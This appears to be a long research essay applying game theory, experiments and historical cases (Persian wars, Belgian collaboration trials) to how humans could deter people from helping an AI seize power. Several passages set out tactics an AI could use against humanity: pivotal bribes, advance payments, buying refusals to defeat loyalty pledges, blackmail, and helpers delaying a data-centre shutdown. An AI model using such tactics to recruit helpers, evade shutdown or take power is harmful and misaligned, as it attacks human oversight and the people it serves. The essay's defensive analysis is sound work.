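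The people who control what an AI depends on also have leverage over it, and there may be very few of them. Mohseni computes an example in which they are 5 per cent of the population. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92 per cent independent of humans, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. For the rest of the population to stay better off, the AI must already care a good deal about people when it is only half independent. Most of this gap comes from assuming that other people have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a conflict with the AI. The example therefore illustrates a risk but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

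Mohseni's suppliers trade with the AI openly and aren't necessarily defectors. But the result gives a defector less reason to hope that an AI will reward her handsomely because it needs what she can do. If many other people can do it too, the AI has no need to be generous.

### What selective offers depend on

All of these schemes require people to believe the offers. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps its promises, perhaps because it will deal with many more committees and wants a good reputation. An AI that expected to win outright would have no such motive. If people thought there was only a 50% chance that it would keep its promises, it would have to promise the first two helpers in the five-helper example 200 and 160. It might also have to pay at least some of this in advance.

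The scheme for bribing voters is less sensitive to distrust because the AI can pay the token sum immediately and never owes the large reward if everyone votes yes. If the board members thought the AI had only a 10% chance of keeping its word, it could promise them $1,000 each instead of $100 at no extra cost. This stops working once the promises become too large for people to believe, as in Pascal's mugging.

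The outsider must also be able to see what people do. If the board votes in secret, the AI can't tell whose vote was pivotal and can only promise rewards that depend on the result. It then has to offer $100 to each of three members, but the $300 total is still less than the $500 the five would lose. Secrecy gives little protection in other cases, because an AI that asks someone to rent it a server will know whether she has done so.

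The price of joining also depends on what members of the group know about each other. The third person in the earlier example accepts 20 because she knows that two others have already joined the AI. If she thought that nobody had joined yet, she might hold out for much more. An AI that wanted to pressure holdouts would therefore have a reason to publicise its early recruits, although this would expose them to punishment by humans. The pivotal bribes work without publicity, because each member does better by voting yes whatever the others do, and so needs to know only her own offer.

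The AI also faces a renegotiation problem. Once the first two people have helped it and others have followed, it has a strong incentive to cut their rewards. Recruits who foresee this will ask for their reward at the start, when the AI has least to give. People whose help the AI needs continually run less risk, since they can stop helping if it doesn't reward them.

### How groups can protect themselves

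Sharing the payments is a strong defence. Suppose the five potential helpers agree to split equally anything the AI pays to any of them, along with whatever the holdouts have. Each then cares only about the group's total. That total is 500 if everyone refuses, and the AI can't profitably pay more than 275, so nobody accepts. The agreement fails if a member can hide what she receives, and some payments, such as a post in an AI's government, would be hard to divide.

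Voters can achieve the same thing with contracts that require anyone who votes yes to pay those who vote no. Dal Bó shows that large enough payments can raise the price of a vote as high as the voters like. The voters need the money and a way to enforce the contract, and he suggests that political parties exist partly to provide that discipline. A court would be a poor enforcer if the AI might soon control it.

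Personal accountability also makes bribery more expensive. Suppose each board member would lose $30 by voting yes, whatever the result, because her colleagues or the public would blame her. The AI can still make sure nobody is pivotal, but it has to compensate at least four people for the blame, so its costs rise from half a cent to about $120. Public voting also lets the AI see who was pivotal, so it is better than secret voting only if this blame is strong and well informed.

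The board could change its voting rule as well. Dal Bó considers a rule that lets members vote secretly, after hearing the offers, on whether to require unanimity. The cost of bribery then depends on how many votes the change needs:

| Votes needed to switch to unanimity | Cost of bribing the board |
|---|---|
| All five | $100 |
| Three | $300 |
| One | $500 |

If a single member can demand unanimity, the AI has to compensate everyone in full. But that member could also block proposals that all the others have good reason to want, so few organisations could work this way. The rule may still suit rare, irreversible decisions, such as giving up the ability to shut an AI down.

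A group may prefer to forbid separate deals altogether, and Genicot's work on bonded labour gives an economic argument for doing so. Workers who agree to bondage can destroy other workers' alternatives, and Genicot concludes that a ban on such contracts could leave many workers better off. A weaker rule would require the AI to offer everyone the same terms, which roughly doubles the average reward it must promise in the ranked-offer example. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which unequal offers could succeed even when people talked to one another. An AI willing to fight humanity wouldn't obey either rule, so the authorities would have to enforce it against the people who accept the offers.

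Making refusal safe would also help. *Contracting with externalities and outside options* (2006) proves that, in a bargaining model without coordination failures, the outcome is efficient if what people get by refusing doesn't depend on what others do. A strike fund brings workers closer to this. Humans could set up a similar fund to support people who turned down an AI's offers during a conflict, but it couldn't protect them after the AI had won.

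Bargaining as a single party is the strongest defense, because the AI can't make separate offers to the members. This is easier for a few companies than for millions of strangers, and in 2026 staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter urging their companies to stand together. But a single negotiator can be easier to corrupt than a group that votes by secret ballot. If the five board members let one member decide for all of them, the AI would need to pay only that member $100, unless she cared about the other four's losses.

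### Selective offers to AIs

Humans could make offers of this kind to AIs. If a plan to seize power needed the silence of five AIs, humans would have to win over only one of them, and they could promise the best terms to whichever reported the plan first. If each AI feared that another would report the plan, even modest terms might be enough.

Competition between AIs can also improve the terms humans get. In Mohseni's model, two or more AIs that want an exclusive partnership with humans bid against one another until the winner gains nothing from the partnership and humans receive the full value of their cooperation. That value still falls to zero as the AIs learn to manage without people.

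AIs may be much harder to divide than humans, though. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs run by the same developer, might bargain as a single party. Copies that reason identically might also expect to make the same choice, in which case none could hope to be the only one to accept an offer. Humans would also have to convince an AI that they would keep their side of the bargain once they no longer needed its help.

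## Theory: rewards and punishments that depend on who wins

As in Apolte's account of revolutions, the AI can reward its helpers only if it wins, and humanity can punish them only if the AI loses. So as the AI becomes more likely to win, the expected reward for helping it rises and the expected punishment falls.

### The sanction needed to deter

For one person among a great many, defection pays if p·kR is greater than (1 − p)·S. Solving for S gives the smallest sanction that removes the gain:

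S = p·kR / (1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds on an AI victory. The sanction has to equal the expected reward multiplied by those odds, so it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The middle column of the table gives this sanction for the usual expected reward of 25. The last column gives the expected reward the AI would have to offer to cancel out the usual sanction of 40.

| Chance that the AI wins (p) | Sanction needed if kR is 25 | Expected reward needed if S is 40 |
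|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 40 |
| 0.65 | 46.4 | 21.5 |
| 0.9 | 225 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 2,475 | 0.4 |

If the AI's chance of winning rises from 50 to 99 per cent, humanity must threaten a punishment 99 times as large, while the AI can cut its offer by about 99 per cent. Threats of later punishment are therefore weakest when the AI is close to winning, which is when humanity most needs people to refuse it.

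A court can also take away only so much. In the running example, a loyal person's life after a human victory is worth 100, so a defector who is executed loses about 100. The threat of execution deters her only while p is below 0.8. A victor could go further by torturing defectors or punishing their families, but many people who had just defended humanity would refuse to do either.

Another drawback of very heavy sanctions is that they can make a defector want the AI to win. Under the usual sanction she still hopes for a human victory, but once the sanction is above 75, she is better off if the AI wins. This matters most for people with real influence. Suppose an engineer has already done enough to incur the full sanction and could now raise the AI's chances by another 30 percentage points. He would lose 10.5 by doing so if the sanction were 40, but gain 45 if it were 225. Courts would need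 to reserve their heaviest penalties for the most damaging help, because otherwise a person who had rented the AI one server would have no reason to stop helping it.

### Three attempts to manage the problem

When Xerxes, the king of Persia, invaded Greece in 480 BC, many Greek communities submitted to him. According to Herodotus's *Histories*, the Greeks who chose to fight swore an oath against them. If the allies won, they would dedicate to the god at Delphi the possessions of all Greeks who had willingly gone over to Persia. The Greek verb can also mean taking a tenth, but the translator G. C. Macaulay thought the allies meant all the possessions.

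A city that gave Persia a 90 per cent chance of winning would have discounted even the threat of losing everything to a tenth of its value. The allies also exempted anyone who had submitted under compulsion. This was fair, but nearly any city in the path of Xerxes' army could claim the exemption. The oath may have done more to bind the allies to one another than to frighten the cities that had already submitted.

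The allies also did not punish everyone they had threatened. They never formally punished the Thessalians, who had submitted to the Persians. But Herodotus writes that after defeating the Persians at Plataea, the allies besieged Thebes until it gave up the leaders of its pro-Persian party. One of them, Attaginus, escaped, and the Spartan commander Pausanias let his sons go because they had taken no part in the treason. The other prisoners expected to bribe their way out of a trial, but Pausanias suspected this and had them executed without one.

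The Allies of the Second World War made their best-known threat when they were already winning. In a message to Stalin (1943), Winston Churchill proposed a joint warning that Germans who had taken part in atrocities would stand trial in the countries where they had committed them. He expected this to deter some of them "now that they know they are going to be beaten". The formula supports this expectation. If a potential offender gives his own side only a 10 per cent chance of winning, a sanction of less than 3 if it loses is enough to cancel a reward of 25 if it wins.

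In the published *Moscow Declaration on atrocities* (1943), the Allies told those who had not yet shed innocent blood to "beware lest they join the ranks of the guilty". They offered nothing to people who were already guilty. Churchill believed that an earlier threat had made the Germans treat the Poles less harshly, but he gave no details and was arguing for another threat at the time. The Declaration's warning was about murder, not merely helping the enemy, so it is an imperfect parallel to a threat against defectors.

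A government can also try to protect its supporters from the other side's revenge. Suppose an AI threatened to take 15 from every loyal person if it won, and everyone believed the threat. The incentive to defect would rise from 25 to 40, and p* would fall from 0.615 to 0.5. English subjects faced such threats in the fifteenth century, when rival kings fought for the throne and the winner could condemn the loser's followers as traitors.

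Henry VII, who had won the crown in battle, addressed this in the Treason Act of 1495 (*The Act 11 Hen. 7 1495*). Under it, nobody who fought for the king "for the tyme being" could lose life, land or goods for doing so, however the battle ended. The Act also declared any later law to the contrary void. People who afterwards deserted their allegiance lost the protection. A subject could therefore serve the king in power without guessing how long he would last.

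The Act's weakness was that it mattered most if Henry's side lost, and its enforcement would then depend on the rival who had beaten him. The historian Elton describes it as an attempt to draw a line under the past, and thinks Francis Bacon exaggerated in presenting it as far-seeing statesmanship. A new king would at least have needed soldiers and officials, who would want the same protection for themselves. An AI might not need such people, and no human parliament could pass a law that would bind it after it had won.

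Humans could use the idea in the other direction by promising not to punish people who merely obeyed an AI that already controlled the place where they lived. Only people who helped it win would then face punishment.

### How far Belgium carried out its threats

Punishing defectors after a human victory can't undo what they did, so a potential defector may doubt that anyone will punish them. Victors often punish people anyway, as the restored English monarchy did with the men who had condemned Charles I to death. But many people escape punishment even when a government is serious about it, as happened in Belgium with those who had collaborated with the German occupiers.

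Conway (1997), in *Justice in Post-War Belgium*, describes how the Belgian government in exile in London issued decrees during the occupation to prepare for the trials. After the liberation in September 1944, the authorities opened files on 405,067 people accused of collaboration and prosecuted 57,254, or about one in seven. The courts sentenced 2,340 people to life in prison and 2,940 to death, but only 242 of the death sentences, about one in twelve, were carried out. Many prisoners were released in the early 1950s, although Belgium never declared an amnesty and some former collaborators still lacked full civil rights decades later.

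Some of the accused were innocent, so these figures don't measure what share of the guilty escaped. But they suggest how much a potential defector might discount a threat. If she expected only a one-in-seven chance of being tried, the penalty on conviction would have to be seven times as large, which at p = 0.9 means 1,575 instead of 225.

The leniency was unpopular. Conway finds that ordinary Belgians wanted harsher action than any major party did, and that the government's failure to satisfy them was the main reason it lost their support and resigned in February 1945. Many suspected that the courts were punishing minor collaborators while rich and influential ones stayed free. A similar pattern after a conflict with an AI would be especially damaging to deterrence, because the most influential people might also be the AI's most useful helpers.

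### Consequences that arrive before the result

A penalty that a defector suffers at once, whoever wins later, doesn't lose its force as the AI gets stronger. Call it E. She gains by defecting only if

p·kR − (1 − p)·S > E.

With the usual sanction of 40 still in place, an immediate penalty E of 18.5 is enough to deter her at p = 0.9, and 24.35 at p = 0.99. E never has to exceed 25, the expected reward, however certain the AI's victory becomes. A later sanction alone would have to reach 2,475 to deter her at p = 0.99.

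An employer could dismiss a defector and cancel her access to its systems, or the authorities could publish her name. Cancelling her access also stops her from helping the AI. But somebody has to catch her during the conflict. If the authorities catch only half of all defectors, the penalty needed at p = 0.9 doubles to 37. If they also punish a tenth of loyal people by mistake, it rises to about 46, because a person who may be punished anyway has less to lose by defecting.

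Such mistakes are likely when people act in haste. During the liberation of Belgium, crowds and resistance groups seized suspected collaborators, and Conway notes that some of the victims were seized only because of a malicious rumour or because they looked like someone else. A loyal person who lost her job and friends through such a mistake might find an AI's offer more attractive.

The AI can pay people in advance so that their reward doesn't depend on whether it wins. At p = 0.5 the first person to defect would otherwise lose 7.5, so an advance of slightly more than that would win her over, provided she could keep it after a human victory. At p = 0.2 the advance would have to exceed 27. An AI with money could therefore recruit people who thought it would probably lose and who didn't believe its promises. Seizing the advances after a human victory would make them depend on the result again,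 but only if the recipients hadn't already spent them.

Humans can also pay in advance. At p = 0.9, a bonus worth 18.5 for staying loyal would have the same effect as an immediate penalty of that size. A government might be able to pay this to a few hundred engineers who run important data centres. It could hardly pay everyone, but it might not need to if most people had little to offer the AI.

Third parties could help if they could still act whichever side won. An engineer might, for instance, leave a large deposit with a foreign bank and forfeit it if she helped an AI. Similarly, Belgium's government in exile could prepare prosecutions in London while Germany controlled Belgium. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that some human authority could still punish defectors after an AI victory. At p = 0.9 a defector would then face punishment with probability 0.28 instead of 0.1, and the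 sanction needed would fall from 225 to about 80. But if the AI took control of the whole world, it could seize any bank, and a government in exile would have nowhere to go.

### Amnesty

The threat of punishment can keep defectors on the AI's side. Without an amnesty, a defector who returns to the human side gives up the AI's reward and still faces the sanction if humanity wins, so she does better to stay with the AI, however badly it is doing. With a full amnesty, returning gets her 100 instead of 60 if humanity wins, and is worthwhile whenever p is below 0.615.

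Unfortunately, if people foresee an amnesty, defecting can become their better choice. Suppose that the AI has an even chance of winning, that its offer closes tonight, and that next month's news will move its chances to either 80 or 20 per cent, with equal probability. A person who stays loyal throughout can expect 50. If she defects with no prospect of an amnesty, she can expect 42.5. If she counts on a full amnesty, she can defect tonight and return if the news is bad for the AI. She then expects 32 after good news for the AI and 80 after bad news, an average of 56, which is more than the 50 she could expect by staying loyal.

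A partial amnesty can avoid this. Suppose people who return still pay a penalty F if humanity wins:

- Defecting with the option of returning is worth 56 − 0.4F, which is less than loyalty if F is above 15.
- Returning after bad news for the AI is still better than staying with it if F is below 33.75.

Any penalty between those two figures deters people from defecting but still persuades defectors to return. Such a range exists whenever defecting would not have been worthwhile without an amnesty, because an option to return that is barely worth using adds almost nothing to the value of defecting. Finding the range would be difficult in practice, because people would disagree about the odds and the authorities would have to set one penalty for everyone.

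The Allies treated Italy, which had been fighting on Germany's side, in roughly this way after it surrendered in September 1943. Churchill proposed to Stalin that they promise to take useful service against the Germans into account when applying the armistice, but accept Italy only as a "co-belligerent", not as an ally. The surrender terms stayed in force, but Italy could earn some relief from them. However, Italy had already lost, so its choice was easier than that of a defector who thinks the AI may still win.

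An amnesty granted after the conflict comes too late to persuade defectors to return. It may help people live together again, but if potential defectors expect it, the threat of punishment no longer deters them.

### Helping each side a little

People who are unsure who will win may try to stay on good terms with both sides. If rewards and sanctions were proportional to the help given, this would never be the best choice. Someone who gave the AI a tenth of the usual help would get a tenth of the usual gain or loss, so she would do better either to help fully or not to help at all.

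Hedging becomes attractive when a little help earns more than its share of gratitude, or when the helper can explain it away. Suppose a tenth of the usual help brings an expected reward of 10 if the AI wins and a sanction of only 5 if humanity wins:

| | The AI wins | Humanity wins | Expected payoff at p = 0.5 | Expected payoff at p = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay loyal | 0 | 100 | 50 | 35 |
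| Hedge | 10 | 95 | 52.5 | 39.75 |
| Defect fully | 25 | 60 | 42.5 | 37.25 |

Hedging is the best choice for any p between about 0.33 and 0.7, so even people who would refuse to defect outright are tempted to hedge. This creates a small collective action problem of its own. If all million people in the group hedge when the AI starts with an even chance of winning, their combined help raises p to 0.535 and each of them gets about 49.5, compared with 50 if nobody had hedged.

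During the Persian invasion of Greece, some Greeks prepared for either side to win. Gelon, the ruler of Syracuse in Sicily, sent an agent to Delphi with a large sum of money to give to Xerxes, along with tokens of submission, if the Persians won. The people of Corcyra, now Corfu, promised to help the Greeks and manned sixty ships, but Herodotus writes that they kept the fleet off the southern coast to see how the war would go. They expected a Persian victory and planned to tell Xerxes that they had chosen not to resist him. When the Greeks won, the Corcyraeans successfully excused themselves by claiming that seasonal winds had kept their ships from rounding Cape Malea.

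Herodotus may only have been guessing at what the Corcyraeans meant to tell Xerxes. Strictly, they didn't defect, since they gave Persia no help, but the Greeks fought at Salamis without sixty ships they had been promised. An AI could likewise benefit if engineers arrived late to shut down a data centre and blamed traffic.

At p = 0.5, doubling the hedger's sanction from 5 to 10 would remove her gain. But the authorities would have to tell false excuses from true ones to impose it, which would be hard because the winds off Cape Malea really could delay a fleet.

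## Theory: pledges that bind only if enough others join

A person in a stag hunt might defect only because she fears being the only one who stays loyal. Others' ordinary promises don't remove that fear, because someone planning to defect would make them too. An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signers only if a stated number of people sign by a deadline, so signing doesn't commit her to being loyal alone.

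### Two reasons to stay at home

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that is about to flood. A dike six feet high will hold back the river, and a lower one is useless. Each resident can help to build it or stay at home. What a resident gets depends on the other residents and on the rule the mayor announces:

| Rule | Others don't help: she helps / stays at home | Others help: she helps / stays at home |
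|---|---|---|
| No contract | −100 / 0 | 900 / 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign | 0 / 0 | 900 / 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs | 0 / 0 | 900 / 0 |

Without a contract, a resident may stay at home because she expects to waste her effort, or because she hopes the others will build the dike without her. A contract that takes effect once enough residents sign removes the risk of waste, but she can still gain 50 by free riding. If the contract needs every signature, she cannot free ride, because it binds nobody until she signs.

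The running example divides in the same way. Suppose the AI starts with an even chance of winning, and a pledge of loyalty needs 671,000 signatures from the million members. If the pledge takes effect and the signers keep their word, the share of defectors can't reach the tipping point of about 33 per cent, so each signer is better off staying loyal anyway. She gives up nothing by signing, and her signature might be the one that makes the pledge take effect.

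If the AI starts with a 65 per cent chance of winning, the pledge achieves less. Suppose 800,000 people sign and stay loyal while the other 200,000 defect. The signers get 28 each and the defectors get 34.8. If the pledge had failed and everyone had defected, each would have got 25. So everybody wants the pledge to succeed, but each person would rather leave the signing to others.

### Needing every signature

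Refunding contributions to a failed project helps, but it doesn't rule out failure. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, studied groups in which each person gives a fixed amount or nothing, and the project goes ahead only if enough people give. With or without refunds, there are equilibria in which exactly the required number contribute and others in which the project fails. Tabarrok considers a town of 25 people whose mayor will build a dike only if everyone signs, and counts more than 33 million equilibria, only one of which results in a dike.

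Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reach a more hopeful result for people who can choose how much to give. Suppose a streetlight costs $100 and is worth $60 to each of two neighbours, and their offers are refunded if they total less than $100. If each offers nothing, neither can gain by paying the whole $100 alone, so they may end up without the light. But neither should ever offer more than $60, so each neighbour can see that an offer below $40 will never be enough, and that she loses nothing if a larger one fails. If both reason this way and allow for small mistakes by the other, they end up offering exactly $100 between them.

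This argument requires each neighbour to know what the light is worth to the other, and a small shortfall to cause a large loss. If giving a dollar less meant only a dollar's worth less light, each neighbour would gain by cutting her offer. Loyalty normally involves no such sharp loss, because one more loyal person lowers the AI's chances by less than one in a million. A pledge has to create that loss by lapsing if it is even one signature short.

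The philosopher David Schmidtz defended contracts of this kind in *The Limits of Government* (1991), as an alternative to making people pay for public goods through taxes. He acknowledged that some people would be "honest holdouts", who don't want the good at the price asked. Klosko (1992), reviewing the book, replies that people who do want it could pretend to be honest holdouts, and that requiring unanimity would give anyone who refused enormous leverage. Another review, *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, attributes the temptation to hold out to the possibility of a second contract. If the organiser may come back with one that leaves out the holdouts, people can gain by refusing the first.

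An organiser would find it hard to rule out a second attempt. If 999,999 people had signed at p₀ = 0.65, they would each get almost 35 by going ahead without the last person and 25 by abandoning the pledge. Honest refusals are also nearly unavoidable in a group this large. Even if each member had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the pledge would fail 63 per cent of the time. With ten engineers who each had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, it would fail less than 10 per cent of the time, so unanimity is a more realistic demand for small groups of people who are hard to replace.

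### A bonus for signing

Tabarrok's "dominant assurance contract" pays signers a bonus if too few people sign. In his example, from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur will carry it out if all ten pay $80, and will otherwise pay $5 to everyone who signed. The table compares this with a cheaper project, costing $640, that needs only eight people to pay $80:

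| Others who sign | Ten needed: sign / refuse | Eight needed: sign / refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | $5 / $0 | $5 / $0 |
| Seven | $5 / $0 | $20 / $0 |
| Eight | $5 / $0 | $20 / $100 |
| Nine | $20 / $0 | $20 / $100 |

When the contract needs all ten people, signing is better in every row, so each person has reason to sign whether or not they trust the others to. If everyone reasons this way, the contract succeeds and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. When it needs only eight, the bonus still rules out total failure, but two people can free ride. Tabarrok points out that signing would be the best choice at any threshold if the entrepreneur could exclude people who hadn't signed from the benefits, as the owner of a bridge can.

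The result depends on the assumptions that everyone values the project equally, knows that the others do, and cares only about the average payoff, not about risk, and that a court will enforce the contract. The entrepreneur must also be able to afford the bonuses and must expect a profit. In the first example, that profit could be almost $200 if each person paid nearly $100 instead of $80. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to bring the price down to cost. He writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses have worked in laboratory tests.

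The scheme raises much less money when people's valuations vary and may be close to zero. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* considers a case where each person's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some maximum. The best threshold for the entrepreneur is then about half the group, and the contract succeeds about half the time. If the maximum is $100, the entrepreneur can expect to raise about $200 from 100 people for a good worth $5,000 to them in total, and about $20,000 from a million people for a good worth $50 million. Revenue grows only with the square root of the group's size because the chance that any one signature decides the result shrinks as the group grows. Tabarrok had written that profit would grow in proportion to the group's size, which the essay attributes to an apparent mathematical error.

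A loyalty pledge has a similar weakness in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it needs 800,000 signatures at p₀ = 0.65 and is as likely to succeed as to fail. If each member independently signs with a probability of about 80 per cent, a member's chance of being the decisive signer is about one in a thousand. She loses 6.8 by signing a pledge that would have succeeded without her, so signers must get a bonus of about 6.8 when the pledge fails to make signing worthwhile. But they would then get 31.8 if the pledge failed and 28 if it succeeded, which would give them a reason to talk other people out of signing.

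In the stag hunt, even a small bonus makes universal refusal unstable. A signer gives up nothing if the pledge succeeds, and if she expects it to fail, she can sign for the bonus. A guarantor to fund the bonus is hard to find, because loyalty produces no revenue for an entrepreneur. The obvious candidate is a government, acting for the billions of people outside the group who would benefit.

### Choosing the number

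In a stag hunt, the threshold should be high enough that the people who don't sign are too few to reach the tipping point. That takes about 67 per cent of the group if p₀ is 0.5 and about 96 per cent if it is 0.6. An organiser who underestimates the AI will set the threshold too low. She might ask for 67 per cent because she thinks p₀ is 0.5 when it is really 0.6. If everyone who hasn't signed then defects, each signer could gain 6.5 by breaking her word. A higher threshold protects signers against this mistake but makes the pledge more likely to fail. The organiser could also run several pledges with different thresholds at the same time, so that cautious people could wait for a larger number without stopping others from signing.

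In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold should be at least 714,000, the size at which a loyal coalition becomes worth having. Above that number, raising the threshold reduces free riding but increases the risk of failure. Tabarrok's entrepreneur sets the threshold slightly above the number of people he expects to sign, because a signature is then most likely to be decisive. This maximises profit, but a government that cared mainly about preventing an AI victory might choose a lower threshold, accepting more free riding for a better chance of success.

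Even if the pledge names a number, people may also be unsure how many loyal people it would take to defeat the AI. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that groups often contribute too little when they don't know how much they need. But McBride (2003) finds that a little uncertainty about the threshold can raise participation if the benefits of success are large enough, and reduce it if they are small. The stakes in a conflict with an AI are extremely high, but a selfish member weighs them against what she would lose by staying loyal, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

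### Keeping names hidden until enough have signed

People may hesitate to sign if a failed pledge would give the AI a list of its opponents. Suppose the AI would take 15 from every known signer if it won. If a public pledge failed at p₀ = 0.5 and everybody then defected, the AI would have an 85 per cent chance of winning, so each signer would expect to lose 12.75 by having signed. A bonus would have to exceed that amount to leave signers better off.

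*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way to protect people who fear going first. In its main example, a victim of sexual harassment gives her complaint to a trusted agent, who forwards it only after receiving a set number of complaints about the same person. She doesn't know whether hers is the first, and nobody can accuse later complainants of copying her. An agent collecting loyalty pledges could likewise keep every name secret until the threshold was met, and destroy the list if the deadline passed first.

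Many pledges held in escrow may never be released. Nebraska once let people in lawsuits deposit settlement offers that the other side would see only if the two offers matched. They deposited 252 offers but settled only one case. Keeping a failed loyalty pledge secret could help, because news of the failure might convince people that most of the others would defect. But if signers receive a bonus when a pledge fails, they will know that it failed.

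The agent's list would also be an obvious target for an AI. Several agents in different countries could each hold part of an encrypted list, so no agent could read it without the others. This would protect against one corrupt agent, but not against an AI that can break into all their systems or deceive the people who run them. Once the threshold is met, the agents could announce an audited total without naming anyone. But if the names stay secret, friends and employers can't hold signers to their promise.

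### Loyalty is hard to observe

A person who pledges never to help an AI has to keep her word every day for years, whereas a person who pledges money to a bridge pays once. The organiser can see that payment, but the only evidence that someone has never helped the AI is that nobody has caught her doing so. Klosko raised a similar objection to Schmidtz's contract, that in a large society often nobody would know whether a particular person had contributed. If only one breach in ten were discovered, an immediate penalty would have to be ten times as large to deter a signer as it would if every breach were discovered.

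Signers could promise visible acts instead. Engineers might agree to work on sensitive systems only in pairs, let auditors inspect their access logs, and report any offer from an AI within a day. These duties are easier to check, but they cover only the ways of helping an AI that somebody has thought of, and they apply mostly to people whose employers already monitor their work.

A harsher option is what Ayres and Unkovic call a commitment escrow, in which people deposit something damaging to themselves. They cite Thomas Schelling's account of a Denver addiction clinic. A doctor there might write a letter to the state medical board confessing to cocaine use, and the clinic would send it if a random test showed he had used the drug again. But no such test exists for secretly helping an AI. An AI that stole the letters could also blackmail the signers, and might recruit more helpers than the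 pledge had deterred.

### Signatures that mean nothing

Someone who secretly plans to defect has as much reason to sign a pledge as to make a plain promise, and can break either. A bonus paid to signers if the pledge fails also attracts people who don't care about the result. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, an online discussion of paying to stop an asteroid, expected some people to sign such contracts only for the bonus and perhaps to sabotage them. An AI could also invent signers and collect their bonuses.

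If one signer in five is insincere and 671,000 people sign at p₀ = 0.5, only about 537,000 will stay loyal. If everyone else defects, p rises to 0.66, and each sincere signer would have done better to defect too. The organiser can allow for this by asking for about 838,000 signatures. But if more than a third of signers are insincere, even a million signatures aren't enough.

Identity checks would remove the invented signers, and a deposit that signers forfeit for breaking the pledge would discourage those who want only the bonus. But the deposit would also exclude people who can't afford it, and someone who plans to break the pledge and is confident of not being caught can pay it as readily as a loyal signer.

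### An opponent that can pay more

Unanimity protected the board in Dal Bó's voting example, because the AI had to bribe every member. It makes a pledge of loyalty easier to defeat, because the AI needs only one person to refuse. At p₀ = 0.65 that person gives up 10 by refusing, so an advance of slightly more than 10 is enough to bribe her. A larger bonus doesn't raise the advance she would require, because she can't collect the bonus if everyone else signs. With a bonus of $100, her refusal would also leave the guarantor owing almost $100 million to everyone who signed.

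A threshold below 100 per cent makes the AI buy many more refusals. If a pledge needs 671,000 signatures, the AI might offer 340,000 people slightly more than $100 each to refuse, and promise to make up the full loss of anyone whose refusal turned out to be decisive. No single refusal would be decisive, because the AI would have bought more than it needed. The refusals would cost it just over $34 million, while the guarantor would owe $66 million in bonuses if the other 660,000 people all signed. Doubling the bonus would double both amounts, so the guarantor would lose a bidding war against an equally rich AI.

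Escrow is a better defence than a larger bonus because people can take the AI's money and sign anyway if it can't see who has signed. The AI could instead offer to pay everyone if the pledge failed, but in a group this large that would give each person almost no reason to refuse to sign.

After the pledge takes effect, the bonus no longer protects it, because signers can't collect it. At p₀ = 0.65, a signer already gains 2.25 by defecting in secret. Suppose each signer paid a deposit of 30 and would lose it at once if caught. If detection were certain, an AI would have to add about 28 in advance to make defecting worthwhile. The organisers could also let signers who report a bribe keep the money, so each offer would risk exposing the AI. These measures would not stop an AI that could afford to pay a few essential people whatever they asked.

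The pledge must also specify what happens if many signers defect. Suppose 750,000 people have signed and the pledge lapses if fewer than 671,000 remain loyal. An AI that openly buys off 80,000 signers then releases the other 670,000. If the pledge never lapses, signers may be bound to a losing side, which is the danger it was meant to remove. A grace period in which new signers could replace defectors would help with small losses, but would be little use against a sudden wave of defections.

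### When the courts may not last

Tabarrok responds to the objection that an entrepreneur might not pay the bonus by saying that the contract is enforceable, just as a lottery has to pay its prizes. Voluntary guarantees are much weaker. In an experiment described by the American Economic Association, sellers who could choose whether to give refunds honoured only 17 per cent of requests. A guarantor could address this doubt by placing the bonuses with an independent agent before anyone signs. The bonus falls due at the deadline, so courts need to survive only until then.

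Signers have to stay loyal long after they sign. A deposit returned only after a human victory would, like any other delayed sanction, deter defection less and less as the AI grew stronger. Returning it in monthly instalments would restore some of the deterrent while people could still spend the money. But as an AI victory came closer, they might stop caring about money that the AI could confiscate.

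Promises can hold without courts. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that businesses often keep their word because they would otherwise lose future customers. Signers who expect to keep living and working together have a similar reason to keep theirs, and people have also used oaths to bind themselves. Tabarrok is cautious about extending his contract to war, and allows that fleets and armies may need different institutions from bridges and harbours.

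In a stag hunt, signers who trust the count of how many others have signed may need little enforcement. But an AI that grows stronger can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge that needed no courts when it was signed may then depend on them just as they are losing power.

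## Laboratory experiments on coordination and threshold contributions

Theory alone can't settle which of a stag hunt's two stable outcomes a group will reach. Economists have studied the question by having volunteers, mostly students, play such games for small sums of money. None of the volunteers faced an AI, but their choices show how easily trust fails in a group with no traitors, and how well refunds, pledges and bonuses work.

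### Groups that depend on their weakest member

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, gave groups of 14 to 16 students a harsh form of stag hunt. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. The student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only 10 cents.

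All of them did best if all chose 7, and nobody could gain by departing from that, yet the large groups moved towards the worst outcome. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that first-round choices varied widely and that 72 per cent of the students had reached an effort of 1 within ten rounds. The students understood the game, since 84 per cent chose 7 at once when the experimenters made effort free, and 96 per cent had reached it by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, the same students lowered their effort faster than before, with 84 per cent at the lowest level within five rounds.

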